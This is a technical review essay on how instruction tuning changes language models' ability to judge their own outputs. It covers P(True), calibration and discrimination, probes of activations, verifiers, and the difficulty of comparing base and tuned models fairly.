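# How instruction tuning changes a language model's judgement of its own outputs, and what this means for self-correction

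## What it means for a language model to judge its own output

A language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Drawing tokens from those probabilities, one after another, produces new text. The same network can also produce an assessment of a finished text, including one it generated. Since about 2022, researchers have built many methods in which the model drafts an answer and evaluates it, and the draft is then kept, discarded or rewritten. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, describes the motive for these methods as the hypothesis that spotting an error is easier than avoiding one.

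Researchers have tried most of these methods on models already trained to follow instructions. It is unclear whether the methods depend on that training. To answer that, we first need to know what the training consists of.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code, and adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The training objective does not reward true continuations over false ones. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks contain worked examples of mistakes, and a base model learns to continue those as readily as the correct solutions.

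Instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning or SFT, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on examples that pair an instruction with a response worth imitating. A chat template uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and the loss counts only errors on the response tokens.

Preference tuning uses comparisons, each made up of an instruction, a preferred response and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains the language model directly to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses.

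Reinforcement learning for reasoning needs problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code. The model writes attempts, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole training sequence for one family of models and publish the checkpoints along the way. Two of their model lines, Think and Instruct, go from the base model through instruction tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning. A third, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Most developers usually publish only one base model and one "instruct" or "chat" model that has been through every training stage, so a difference between the two could come from any stage.

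The word "base" has also become ambiguous. Many developers now end pretraining with a midtraining phase, a shorter run on selected data, and Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in theirs "to lay groundwork for post-training". The midtraining mix of the earlier OLMo 2, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of tasks rewritten as instructions. These models are still base models in the sense that they have only been trained to predict the next token. But if such a model is decent at answering "is this correct?", pretraining on ordinary text may not be the only reason. Chan and colleagues still distinguish base models from post-trained ones, because pretraining data does not exclude wrong answers while post-training data is selected for right ones. That seems correct about the training objective, but it leaves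 open how much instruction-like behaviour a given base model has learned.

### From answer to verdict to action

Self-evaluation is easier to study as a series of steps. First, the model writes an answer. Its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes the text) and token probabilities then carry some information about whether the answer is good, called the internal signal. If someone asks, the model gives a verdict. Finally, the verdict is used to select one of several answers, steer generation in progress, prompt a revision, or supply training data.

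A language model's activations can contain information about a text that its answers mostly don't reflect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this on a related task, in which six base models and their tuned versions judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Laubrock recorded the models' answers and also trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read the models' activations. He scored both with d′, a measure of how well a judge separates two classes, where 0 is chance. On summaries of textbook chapters, the probes reached a median of 3.70, close to the highest value that the sample size allowed, while the base models' answers ranged from −0.12 to 1.64. However, the models had not written these texts, and classifiers that used only word frequencies did about as well as the probes, so a successful probe need not mean that the network had computed a judgement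 of its own.

Kamoi and colleagues reserve "self-correction" for methods that rewrite the response, and they treat generating many answers and ranking them as a competing approach. This report uses the term for both, because the success of both depends on the model's ability to evaluate what it wrote.

### Ways to ask for a verdict

The cheapest way is to ask a yes-or-no question and read the probabilities of the two possible replies without generating anything. Kadavath and colleagues introduced this in 2022 under the name P(True): show the model a question and its own proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and take the probability of "True" as its confidence. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, compute it as

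$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b-a}}$$

where $a$ is the highest raw score (logit) that the model gives to any spelling of "True", and $b$ the highest that it gives to any spelling of "False". The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0.5 when the two scores are equal.

The formula compares the two words only with each other. A model that gives 0.9% of its probability to "True", 0.1% to "False" and the remaining 99% to unrelated tokens still has a P(True) of 0.9. This matters for base models, which may be about to produce something other than an answer. Laubrock therefore checks how much probability falls on the two answer words and excludes conditions below 30% from his statistical comparisons. Model families differ widely. On one true-or-false task, the Gemma 3 base models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the answer words, while the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models judged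 every pair correctly. The order of the options can also matter. The OLMo 2 base model called 89% of short chat messages AI-written with one order and none of them with the other.

Numerical scores, say from 1 to 5, are harder to use because the model must apply the scale consistently, many answers tie, and somebody has to decide which scores count as a pass. Yeom and colleagues had a separate judge model score answers this way and counted 4 and 5 as correct. On a sample of answers from a multiple-choice benchmark, the judge model passed 66.0%, while human reviewers passed 37.9%.

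Asking a model to choose between two answers avoids the need for a rating scale, but the model then cannot indicate that both are wrong. Careful experimenters ask twice, swapping the order of the answers, because the order can affect the choice.

The model can also write a critique explaining what is wrong with its output. Of these formats, only a written critique shows a reviser what to change. It is also the hardest format for a base model, which has to write several sentences of relevant assessment and then stop, whereas P(True) can be read from a single token position.

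### Ranking answers and accepting them

Suppose a model gives P(Yes) = 0.99 to a right answer and 0.98 to a wrong one. The model has ranked them correctly, but anyone who accepts every answer above 0.5 will accept both.

This model has discrimination, for which the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5, and this model scores a perfect 1.0.

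Calibration is what it lacks. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ answers into bins $B_b$ by confidence and average the gap between mean confidence $\bar p_b$ and actual accuracy $\bar y_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

Both answers in the example fall into the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.985 and accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.485, which is very poor. Conversely, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 for every answer has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its verdicts can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

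Discrimination can improve without calibration improving, in measurements as well as in toy cases. Yeom and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models on three benchmarks in six languages. When the answer was in the same language as the question, or as the request for a verdict, AUROC rose on two of the benchmarks for nearly every model, but calibration improved on neither. Average ECE on the three benchmarks ranged from 0.27 to 0.37.

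Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) applied isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy, and cut ECE from 0.325 to 0.164. Its measure of ranking quality hardly changed, from 0.079 to 0.076 (lower is better). This is expected, because a never-decreasing curve cannot move a right answer above a wrong one that had higher raw confidence. Choosing a different threshold cannot fix poor ranking either, but a few labelled answers are enough to make a model with good discrimination and poor calibration quite usable. In the example, a threshold of 0.985 sorts the two answers perfectly.

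Choosing the best of several answers to a question only requires a model to rank them correctly, while deciding whether to revise an answer requires a confidence threshold that reflects how likely the answer is to be correct. AUROC can overstate a model's ability to choose among answers because researchers tend to pool answers to many different questions when they compute it. A model can then earn a high AUROC by being confident on easy questions and hesitant on hard ones, even if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong answers to the same question.

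### Why base and tuned models are hard to compare

One way to test how instruction tuning affects judgement is to give a base model and its tuned version the same task and compare how well they judge, but the two may need different prompt formats. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base returned gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so the experiment used plain text for the base model and kept the chat template for the tuned one. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the template.

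The common remedy is to show the base model a few solved examples. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) includes a typical pair of prompts: the base model gets two answered trivia questions before the real one, and the tuned model gets an instruction inside its chat template and no examples. But examples convey more than the format. In Laubrock's experiments, sixteen labelled examples reliably improved judgements of short chat messages in 8 of 11 model conditions, including some with tuned models. If only one model gets examples, they account for some of the measured difference between the two.

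Three studies use better designs. Laubrock gives both models the same plain prompt. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows both the same six worked examples first, and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests each kind of model with each kind of prompt. None of these designs is neutral, because plain text is the usual input for a base model and slightly unfamiliar to a tuned one. Small changes to the prompt can also alter the results substantially. When Laubrock moved the question from after the text to before it, the measured effect of post-training in a given model and corpus shifted by 0.30 in d′ on average, while the average size of that effect was only 0.43.

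Chan and colleagues raise a deeper worry, which they call the instruction-following confound. A base model that continues "Answer:" with "C" may go on to write that C is a common mistake. Its task is only to continue the text, so scoring the "C" as its best attempt at a correct answer is unjustified. They tested 13 base models on thousands of short logic prompts, and most used the same surface pattern to complete valid and invalid arguments. They recommend studying reasoning in tuned models instead.

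That advice goes too far for self-evaluation, because it would rule out the question. The concern is strongest for generated text, where a single "Yes" may just be the usual continuation. A constant bias towards "Yes" raises every answer's score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC computed from probabilities. Probes don't require the model to follow an instruction. However, the confound makes negative results ambiguous. If a base model's stated verdicts rank answers no better than chance, the model may lack the information, or it may not have treated the question as something to answer.

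Another problem is that two models judging their own outputs are judging different texts. If a tuned model solves 90% of the problems, a base model solves 60%, and both answer "Yes" to everything, their verdicts are 90% and 60% accurate, though neither has evaluated anything. AUROC removes this artefact, but the stronger solver's remaining errors are probably subtler and harder to catch. An experimenter can fix this by giving both models the same set of answers, but the experiment then no longer measures *self*-evaluation. Verifier gain, the precision of accepted answers minus the solver's own accuracy, is one way to make results from different solvers comparable.

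The test setup can greatly change how base and tuned models compare, even when the models aren't judging their own answers. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. It used Pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts is right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base version of Llama3-70B scored 90.8% without examples and the tuned version scored 58.2%. With eight worked examples, the gap shrank, with the base version scoring 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%.

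Munjal and colleagues sampled the base and tuned models differently, which probably gave the base models more varied attempts. For the base models they used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the twenty most probable first tokens and continues from each, so every attempt begins differently. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which is so close to always taking the most probable token that the twenty attempts will have been nearly identical. The paper's limitations section lists using the same sampling method for both groups as future work.

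Decoding probably doesn't explain all of the tuned models' zero-shot deficit. Adding examples to the prompt raised the tuned Llama3-70B's score by 33 points, and the paper reports no accompanying change in sampling settings, so the prompt must account for a good part of the deficit. The tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer as a structured JSON object, whereas the base models wrote freely and a small helper model extracted the answer. The measured gap also depends on the automatic grader. On the Math-500 benchmark, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another. Some results on MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, also look like copying errors, because the row for the smallest Qwen3 base model with one example is identical to the row for the 8-billion-parameter base model with none.

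On most grade-school problems, large base models get the right answer in at least one of twenty varied attempts. This result is narrower than the question in the title, but still useful. Pass@20 uses the answer key to identify the right answer. Without the key, the model would have to identify it using its own judgement.

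## What a base model already knows about the quality of its text

A base model that solves a problem in one of twenty attempts can pick out the right attempt only if something in the network distinguishes it from the other nineteen. Pretraining encourages such a signal to some degree, because text tends to continue differently after a correct derivation, a student's mistake or a teacher's correction. A model that tracks whether a line of algebra is right will therefore predict textbooks a little better than one that doesn't.

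### Asking base models about their own answers

The early evidence for such a signal comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They studied four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Except in one short experiment, the models had no further training after pretraining. To compute P(True), they sampled an answer at temperature 1, put it into a new prompt with the question and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability the model assigned to "(A)". The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, predicting the last word of a story passage, grade-school mathematics and short Python programs.

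Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. With twenty solved examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved AUROC less, so the model already had much of its ability to rank answers without them. The examples probably show the model how often the answer on this task is "True", which moves all the probabilities towards the right level without changing their order.

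Larger models did better on almost every task. Kadavath and colleagues compared the accuracy of all of a model's answers with the accuracy of those with a P(True) above 0.5. The difference, called the verifier gain, grew with model size. A fixed habit of replying "True" can't explain this result, because it would produce a verifier gain of zero.

Differences in question difficulty might explain part of this result, as they can with a pooled AUROC, and the same researchers found that difficulty is easy to predict. They trained the 52-billion-parameter model to estimate, from a trivia question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and its estimates reached an AUROC of 0.864. This ability transferred poorly to some other tasks, with the trivia-trained model reaching an AUROC of only 0.624 on grade-school mathematics and 0.606 on the story passages.

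At every size, the models were also worse at sorting their own answers into right and wrong than at sorting those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them helped, though mostly on tasks with short answers. If three of the five agree, their agreement is evidence of correctness that a single answer would not provide.

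The short experiment on tuned models used policies that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Their probabilities looked badly miscalibrated on three standard evaluations, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. If the logit of "True" exceeds that of "False" by 5, for example, the correction lowers P(True) from 0.993 to 0.881. It doesn't change how answers rank by P(True), so the AUROC stays the same. Because the same temperature largely worked for all three evaluations, this RLHF run seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence but left it informative. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning could cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix. They also didn't test the tuned policies on P(True) for their own answers, so the result is only weak evidence about self-evaluation.

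### Predicting a judge's scores

P(True) suits questions with a right answer. For open-ended requests, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* whether a base model can predict how another model will rate its answers. Qwen3-4B-Base, with a few examples in its prompt, answered a request and then scored its answer in whole numbers from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 rated the same answer on the same scales without seeing those scores.

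Zhang and colleagues call the agreement between the two sets of ratings calibration, although it doesn't compare confidence with the rate of being right. It is

$$C = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{9}\right)^{2}$$

where MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average distance between the model's rating and the judge's over the five attributes. Perfect agreement gives 1. The researchers computed $C$ before and after a training method of their own, on the validation prompts of HelpSteer2 (a dataset of rated responses) and on three benchmarks of open-ended requests:

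| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Base, before | After | Llama-3-8B-Base, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.731 | 0.501 | 0.749 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.580 | 0.682 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 0.517 | 0.609 | 0.380 | 0.511 |
| WildBench v2 | 0.504 | 0.609 | 0.369 | 0.531 |

Solving the formula for MAE converts these scores into rating points. On HelpSteer2, Qwen missed the judge's rating by roughly 1.8 points before training and 1.3 points after it, while Llama missed by about 2.6 points before training. These conversions are approximate because the published figures average $C$ over many answers, and they underestimate the error.

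The training alternates between two phases. In the first, the model writes eight answers to each prompt and rates each one. Reinforcement learning then updates the whole network to increase a reward. This reward is 0.7 times the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence (scaled to between 0 and 1) plus 0.3 times $C$. An answer with missing or malformed ratings gets a reward of −1, regardless of its quality.

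In the second phase, the researchers take answers from the first phase, replace the model's ratings with the judge's, and train the model to predict the judge's ratings. The loss is computed only on the rating digits. The judge mostly gives middling ratings, so the researchers choose answers whose ratings cover the scale more evenly. Otherwise the model would learn to predict middling ratings well and extreme ones badly.

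Fifteen rounds of this used only 160 different prompts. Reinforcement learning alone, on about 5,000 prompts, brought Qwen to 0.675 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.731 for the two-phase method. But the judge rated up to 19,200 answers over the fifteen rounds, because each round had ten steps of sixteen prompts with eight answers each. That is about a quarter of what the larger run needed, but still a lot of feedback for a method that is supposed to bring out something the model already has.

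### What a constant guess would earn

The claim in the paper's title depends on the scores before training, which Zhang and colleagues describe as well above random guessing. Random guessing is a low bar here. Suppose the judge used all ten ratings equally often. Uniform random guesses would miss by 3.3 points on average and earn a $C$ of roughly 0.4. A program that wrote 5 every time would miss by 2.5 points on average and earn at least

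$$\left(1 - \frac{2.5}{9}\right)^{2} \approx 0.52$$

without reading the answer. That is more than untrained Qwen scored on Arena-Hard and WildBench, and more than untrained Llama scored on anything except AlpacaEval. Llama's 0.380 and 0.369 are no better than random guesses would earn under the same assumption. Real ratings cluster, and clustering makes a constant guess more accurate. A constant would match even Qwen's 0.632 on HelpSteer2 if the judge's ratings lay about 1.8 points from the typical rating on average, which is a fairly wide spread on this scale.

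Zhang and colleagues report no constant-score baseline, so their figures don't establish that either base model could distinguish its better answers from its worse ones before training.

Two worked examples in the paper's appendix show why this matters. In one, the base model wrongly describes the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle. In the other, it suggests clearing browser cookies to fix a desktop flashcard program. Both times it rates itself 8 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The judge gave the second answer only 2 for both helpfulness and correctness, yet the model's ratings earn a $C$ of 0.47 because they are close to the judge's on the other three attributes. Two examples chosen to show the method's benefits can't prove that the base model always gives itself these ratings. But the paper also reports that the base model agrees with the judge better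 in the middle of the scale than at the extremes, which could also happen if the model mostly repeats a few typical ratings.

Their other evidence has the same weakness. Before training, the judge's rating was among Qwen's five most probable digits 77% of the time on HelpSteer2. The researchers compare this with the 50% expected from five digits chosen at random. But Qwen could also beat 50% by ranking the same five digits highest for every text, if the judge gave those ratings more than half the time.

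Squaring the agreement also does not discourage safe guesses in the way the paper intends. Zhang and colleagues square it to penalize large disagreements more heavily. But compared with a linear score, squaring raises the penalty for a one-point miss from 0.11 to 0.21 and for a four-point miss from 0.44 to 0.69, so the penalty for the small miss grows by a larger factor.

A better test would measure, for each attribute, whether the model gives higher ratings to the answers that the judge rates higher. A constant rating always fails this test, just as it always gets an AUROC of 0.5. So the older results from Kadavath and colleagues are better evidence of a signal in base models than these newer ones.

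The evidence that training improved the ratings is stronger, but training also improved the answers, and a model that always rates itself highly becomes more accurate as its answers improve. In the rifle example, the trained model answers correctly and rates itself 8, 8, 8, 3, 2, almost exactly the ratings the base model gave its wrong answer. A version of the method without reinforcement learning comes closer to isolating the effect on the ratings. On HelpSteer2, its answers were about as good as the base model's (0.642 against 0.644), while $C$ rose from 0.632 to 0.696, so the second phase taught the model to match the judge more closely. On the other three benchmarks, this version wrote noticeably worse answers than the base model, with quality falling from 0.560 to 0.464 on WildBench. Restricting the loss to the rating digits didn't prevent this decline, presumably because the same weights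 produce both the ratings and the answers.

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rate the answers again, and the trained models' ratings agreed better with these judges too. The models had therefore learned something more general than GPT-5.4's way of rating. It is unclear how much of this they had already learned before GPT-5.4 rated thousands of their answers.

### Reading quality from activations

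Asking a base model for ratings may not reveal everything its activations contain. Researchers look for the rest with probes trained on texts with known labels.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used this approach to compare a base model with its tuned versions. Their main comparison covers the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a version after instruction tuning only, and the fully post-trained Instruct version. Each model read short statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France", preceded by two true and two false examples. The researchers recorded the activations $h(s)$ at the last token of the prompt, in a chosen layer, and computed a truthfulness direction:

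$$t = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{true}}} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{false}}} h(s)$$

The vector $t$ is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. The probe classifies a new statement by how far its activation points along $t$.

Post-training hardly moved the direction that separates true statements from false ones, which was very similar in all three models. Du and colleagues also applied the base model's direction to the tuned models' activations. They tested it on six sets of statements, on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, each time computing the direction from the other five sets. On the Instruct model's activations, the base model's direction classified an average of 93.2% of statements correctly, compared with 92.7% for the Instruct model's own direction.

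The refusal direction carries over less well. The researchers computed it in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. So the method can detect changes that post-training makes, and it detected little change for truthfulness.

However, the tuned models' activations were somewhat easier to classify. Probes trained on each model's own activations averaged 89.5% accuracy for the base model, 90.6% after instruction tuning and 92.7% for the Instruct model. Most of the difference comes from the statements about cities, where accuracy rose from 81% to 95%. The base model did better on two of the six sets of statements. The statements were also simple, and the researchers supplied them. A direction that separates "Paris is in France"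 from "Seattle is in France" may not separate a model's own sound proofs from its flawed ones.

Evidence on models' own answers is less favourable to base models. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained probes on last-layer activations, taken just before the first token of the reply, to predict whether a model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The probes had a higher AUROC on tuned models than on base models at all four sizes compared, by 0.08 on average. On the Llama base models they reached only 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.50 is chance.

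Some of this deficit is probably due to timing. Given the same prompt, base models tend to write a few filler tokens before they answer, so the probe reads their activations when they may not have started to retrieve the answer. Consistent with this, waiting for one more token raised the base models' AUROC by 0.030 and the tuned models' by only 0.005, but most of the gap remained. Instruction tuning may therefore make information about the coming answer available earlier, or it may create information that the base model lacks. This experiment can't distinguish between the two.

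Yeom and colleagues also report a much larger gap of 0.29 when they predict correctness from the output probabilities, but this prediction uses the probability of the correct option, which requires the answer key. A model that picks its most probable option will almost always be right when the correct option has a high probability, so the tuned models' near-perfect scores of 0.974 to 0.999 are almost guaranteed. The base models' lower scores suggest that their first-token probabilities are a poor guide to the option they eventually choose.

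### Choosing among solutions with hidden states

These probes pool questions of different difficulty. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, tested whether activations also distinguish a right solution from a wrong one to the same problem. They built a verifier with about 2 million parameters that takes the activations a model has already computed while writing a solution. It uses those at the end of each reasoning step and produces a single score. They trained it on 64 sampled solutions per problem, with a loss of

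$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

for every pair of a right solution with score $s_i$ and a wrong one with score $s_j$. The loss is small only when the right solution scores well above the wrong one.

On grade-school problems solved by Qwen3-1.7B, a verifier that received only the final activation from the last layer had an AUROC of 0.691 among solutions to the same problem. With activations from every step and the top four layers, the AUROC rose to 0.724. A verifier of similar size that received the text instead had an AUROC of 0.519. When each verifier picked one of eight solutions, the best activation-based version picked a correct one 86.9% of the time and the text-based version 82.2%.

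This comparison doesn't show that the text lacks the information. The text-based verifier had to learn to process mathematical text from scratch, using solutions to only a few hundred problems, whereas the activations come from a network that can already process it. A 7-billion-parameter verifier that reads the text did about as well as the small activation-based verifier on grade-school problems and better on harder benchmarks.

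The verifier's advantage over simpler signals was also small. Li and Zhu compared it with scores that need no training, such as the total log-probability of the solution, the average entropy of the token probabilities, or the solution's length. For each of sixteen combinations of model and benchmark, they used whichever of these scores worked best, which favours the simple scores because nobody would know the best one in advance. The verifier won in twelve combinations, tied in two and lost in two, and its largest lead was 2.4 percentage points. So a good part of the information that helps with selection may already be in the token probabilities, which any base model provides.

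Li and Zhu ran these experiments on post-trained Qwen3 models, with the models' long "thinking" mode switched off in most tests. Their results therefore show what activations can contain after both pretraining and post-training. Running the same experiment on a base model and its tuned version would show how much of that comes from pretraining.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution about what probes detect. It studies a looped language model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. A probe on activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each reply predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Replies that had already stated an answer by that point were excluded. A fine-tuned language model that read the same text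 was a stronger baseline, and the activations didn't beat it across questions, though some signal remained between two answers to the same question. The sample was small, with only 45 incorrect answers among 412, but the result still shows that the size of a probe's advantage depends heavily on how strong the text-based baseline is. Word-frequency classifiers similarly matched Laubrock's probes.

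### From information to use

A probe is a classifier trained to predict labels, supplied by the researcher, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain enough information to recover those labels. However, the model's later layers may give no weight to the combination of activations the probe learned, in which case the model's output doesn't depend on that information.

Du and colleagues tested whether the output depends on the truthfulness direction $t$ by changing the activations. They added $t$ for a false statement or subtracted it for a true one, then measured how far the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" moved, as a share of the largest possible shift. The base model's direction produced 61% to 83% of that shift in the base model itself, depending on the set of statements. It produced 66% to 90% in the Instruct model, slightly more on average than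 the Instruct model's own direction. So for simple factual statements, a base model's verdict depends on something along this direction, and the tuned model's verdict depends on nearly the same thing.

By contrast, evidence suggests that a model's internal states carry information about errors in its own reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) examined nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters as they wrote step-by-step solutions. A linear probe of their internal states could detect flawed reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, about 0.20 higher than detection from the surface of the text. The probe's AUROC was already 0.79 after the first reasoning step, before any error had appeared in the text. This early result may partly reflect the difficulty of the question, since Kadavath and colleagues could predict from the question alone whether a model would answer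 correctly.

Four attempts to correct the reasoning by intervening on this signal all failed. In one, the researchers copied activations from correct solutions into incorrect ones, which made the text incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. That is a reasonable description of the four interventions, but an intervention that makes the text incoherent is a poor test of whether the model uses the signal at all. A gentler intervention might have revealed an effect that the incoherence hid.

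A developer with labelled solutions can train a probe to detect the signal and use it to select answers, so it may not matter whether the model itself uses the signal. Methods that ask the model to judge an answer need its written judgement to reflect the signal. In these nine models it mostly didn't, since their stated confidence was uninformative about the same errors that the probe detected.

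## How instruction tuning turns an internal signal into a stated verdict

A model's activations may carry information about an error that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The main explanation of how instruction tuning improves self-evaluation is that it connects the two, by teaching the model to treat "Is this correct?" as a question about the text above it and to put the answer in the expected tokens. The rival explanation is that tuning makes the model better at evaluating text. If a base model lacks only the connection, it may need very little training, or just a different way of reading out its judgement, before self-correction methods work with it.

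### From the evaluation prompt to "Yes" and "No"

A prompt might contain a mathematics problem, a worked solution and the line "Is this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The model processes it as one continuous text. At the last position, the final layer produces a vector of activations, which the output matrix turns into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The verdict depends on the logits of "Yes" and "No".

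A base model can fail here by continuing the document. On a web page, such a line might come before another exercise, a row of blanks or an advertisement for tutoring, and the model spreads its probability over them all. In their work on hallucination, Yeom and colleagues observed a mild version of this in the filler tokens that base models write before a short answer. They also measured the share of the last layer's attention that went to the question just before the reply began. This share was 0.09 higher on average in tuned models, which fits the idea that tuning teaches a model to attend to the question when an answer is due.

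The model may also favour one label regardless of the solution. Or its two logits may respond to the topic and wording of the problem but not to whether the solution is right. A simplified formula separates these two failures:

$$\ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}} = b + kq + \varepsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit, and $q$ is the internal signal, which is higher for right solutions than for wrong ones. The constant $b$ is the model's bias towards one label, $k$ is how strongly the signal influences the verdict, and $\varepsilon$ covers irrelevant influences such as wording. A large $b$ shifts every verdict in the same direction, and changing the threshold corrects this. If $k$ is zero, the verdict doesn't depend on the signal, so no threshold will help, even though a probe trained on the activations may still find $q$.

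Instruction tuning could change $b$ and $k$ because many of its training instructions require a label that depends on a supplied text, such as whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. To fit these examples, a network has to make its answer tokens depend on the text above them. The rival explanation is that tuning also improves $q$.

### A failed test on competition problems

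The most direct evidence comes from *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?*, whose abstract is on the 2026 website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The study began with a proposal for training a model without a teacher. If a base model is better at recognising sound reasoning than at producing it, developers could have the model filter its own attempts, then train it on the ones it accepts.

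The researchers pre-registered their test, fixing the design and success criteria before seeing any results. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B base and 51 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers. According to *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, a companion abstract that appears to describe the same study, the problems date from 2018 to 2023, and the model had solved none of them in 1,024 attempts at each. The test failed every criterion, and the researchers cancelled a planned run on a 7-billion-parameter model.

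They then extended the negative result with 17 more measurements on base and tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. This time they measured the log-probability that a model assigned to a fixed final answer after a correct solution and after a corrupted copy of it. The two values were almost equal in every measurement. The researchers took this for a general limit on how well language models can tell good reasoning from bad.

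A reviewer found the flaw, which was that the corruption changed the reasoning but left the final answer visible. For example, a correct solution might read "12 × 7 = 84, and 84 + 6 = 90, so the answer is 90", and the corrupted copy "12 × 7 = 82, and 82 + 6 = 90, so the answer is 90". A model asked for the answer after either text can copy "90" from the end. The log-probability of "90" is then high both times, so the gap between the two is close to zero even if the network's activations reflect the mistake. The measurement therefore could not have detected sensitivity to the reasoning in any model. It also found none in tuned models, which might have been a warning that the measurement was flawed.

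### Noticing an error and stating it

The researchers replaced the faulty measurement with four new tests, which they ran on eleven configurations of open-weight models. These came from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 families and from DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a set of smaller models that the company DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning written by its R1 model. One test used corrupted solutions with a changed final answer, so that copying could no longer hide the difference. Another asked for an explicit YES or NO. A third varied the format of the prompt. The last measured the surprise of each token in the solution,

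$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is large when the model gave the token a low probability in view of everything before it.

Two of the tests gave a positive result for every model on every problem. The researchers call the ability these tests measure "perception", and the ability to express it as a verdict "verbalization". Verbalization depended on the model family. All the Qwen models and all the distilled ones passed the YES-or-NO test, while the Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 base models gave almost the same verdicts on correct and corrupted solutions. In the formula, $k$ was close to zero for these three models.

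"Perception" overstates some of this. After "12 × 7 =", a network that has learned multiplication gives most of its probability to "84", so any other number has high surprisal. Pretraining trains the network to make this kind of prediction. But to use this information in a verdict many tokens later, the network would have to carry it forward, and high surprisal at the altered token doesn't show that it did. The test with changed final answers has a different weakness. If the test still scores the original answer, a model may give that answer a lower probability only because it copies the changed one.

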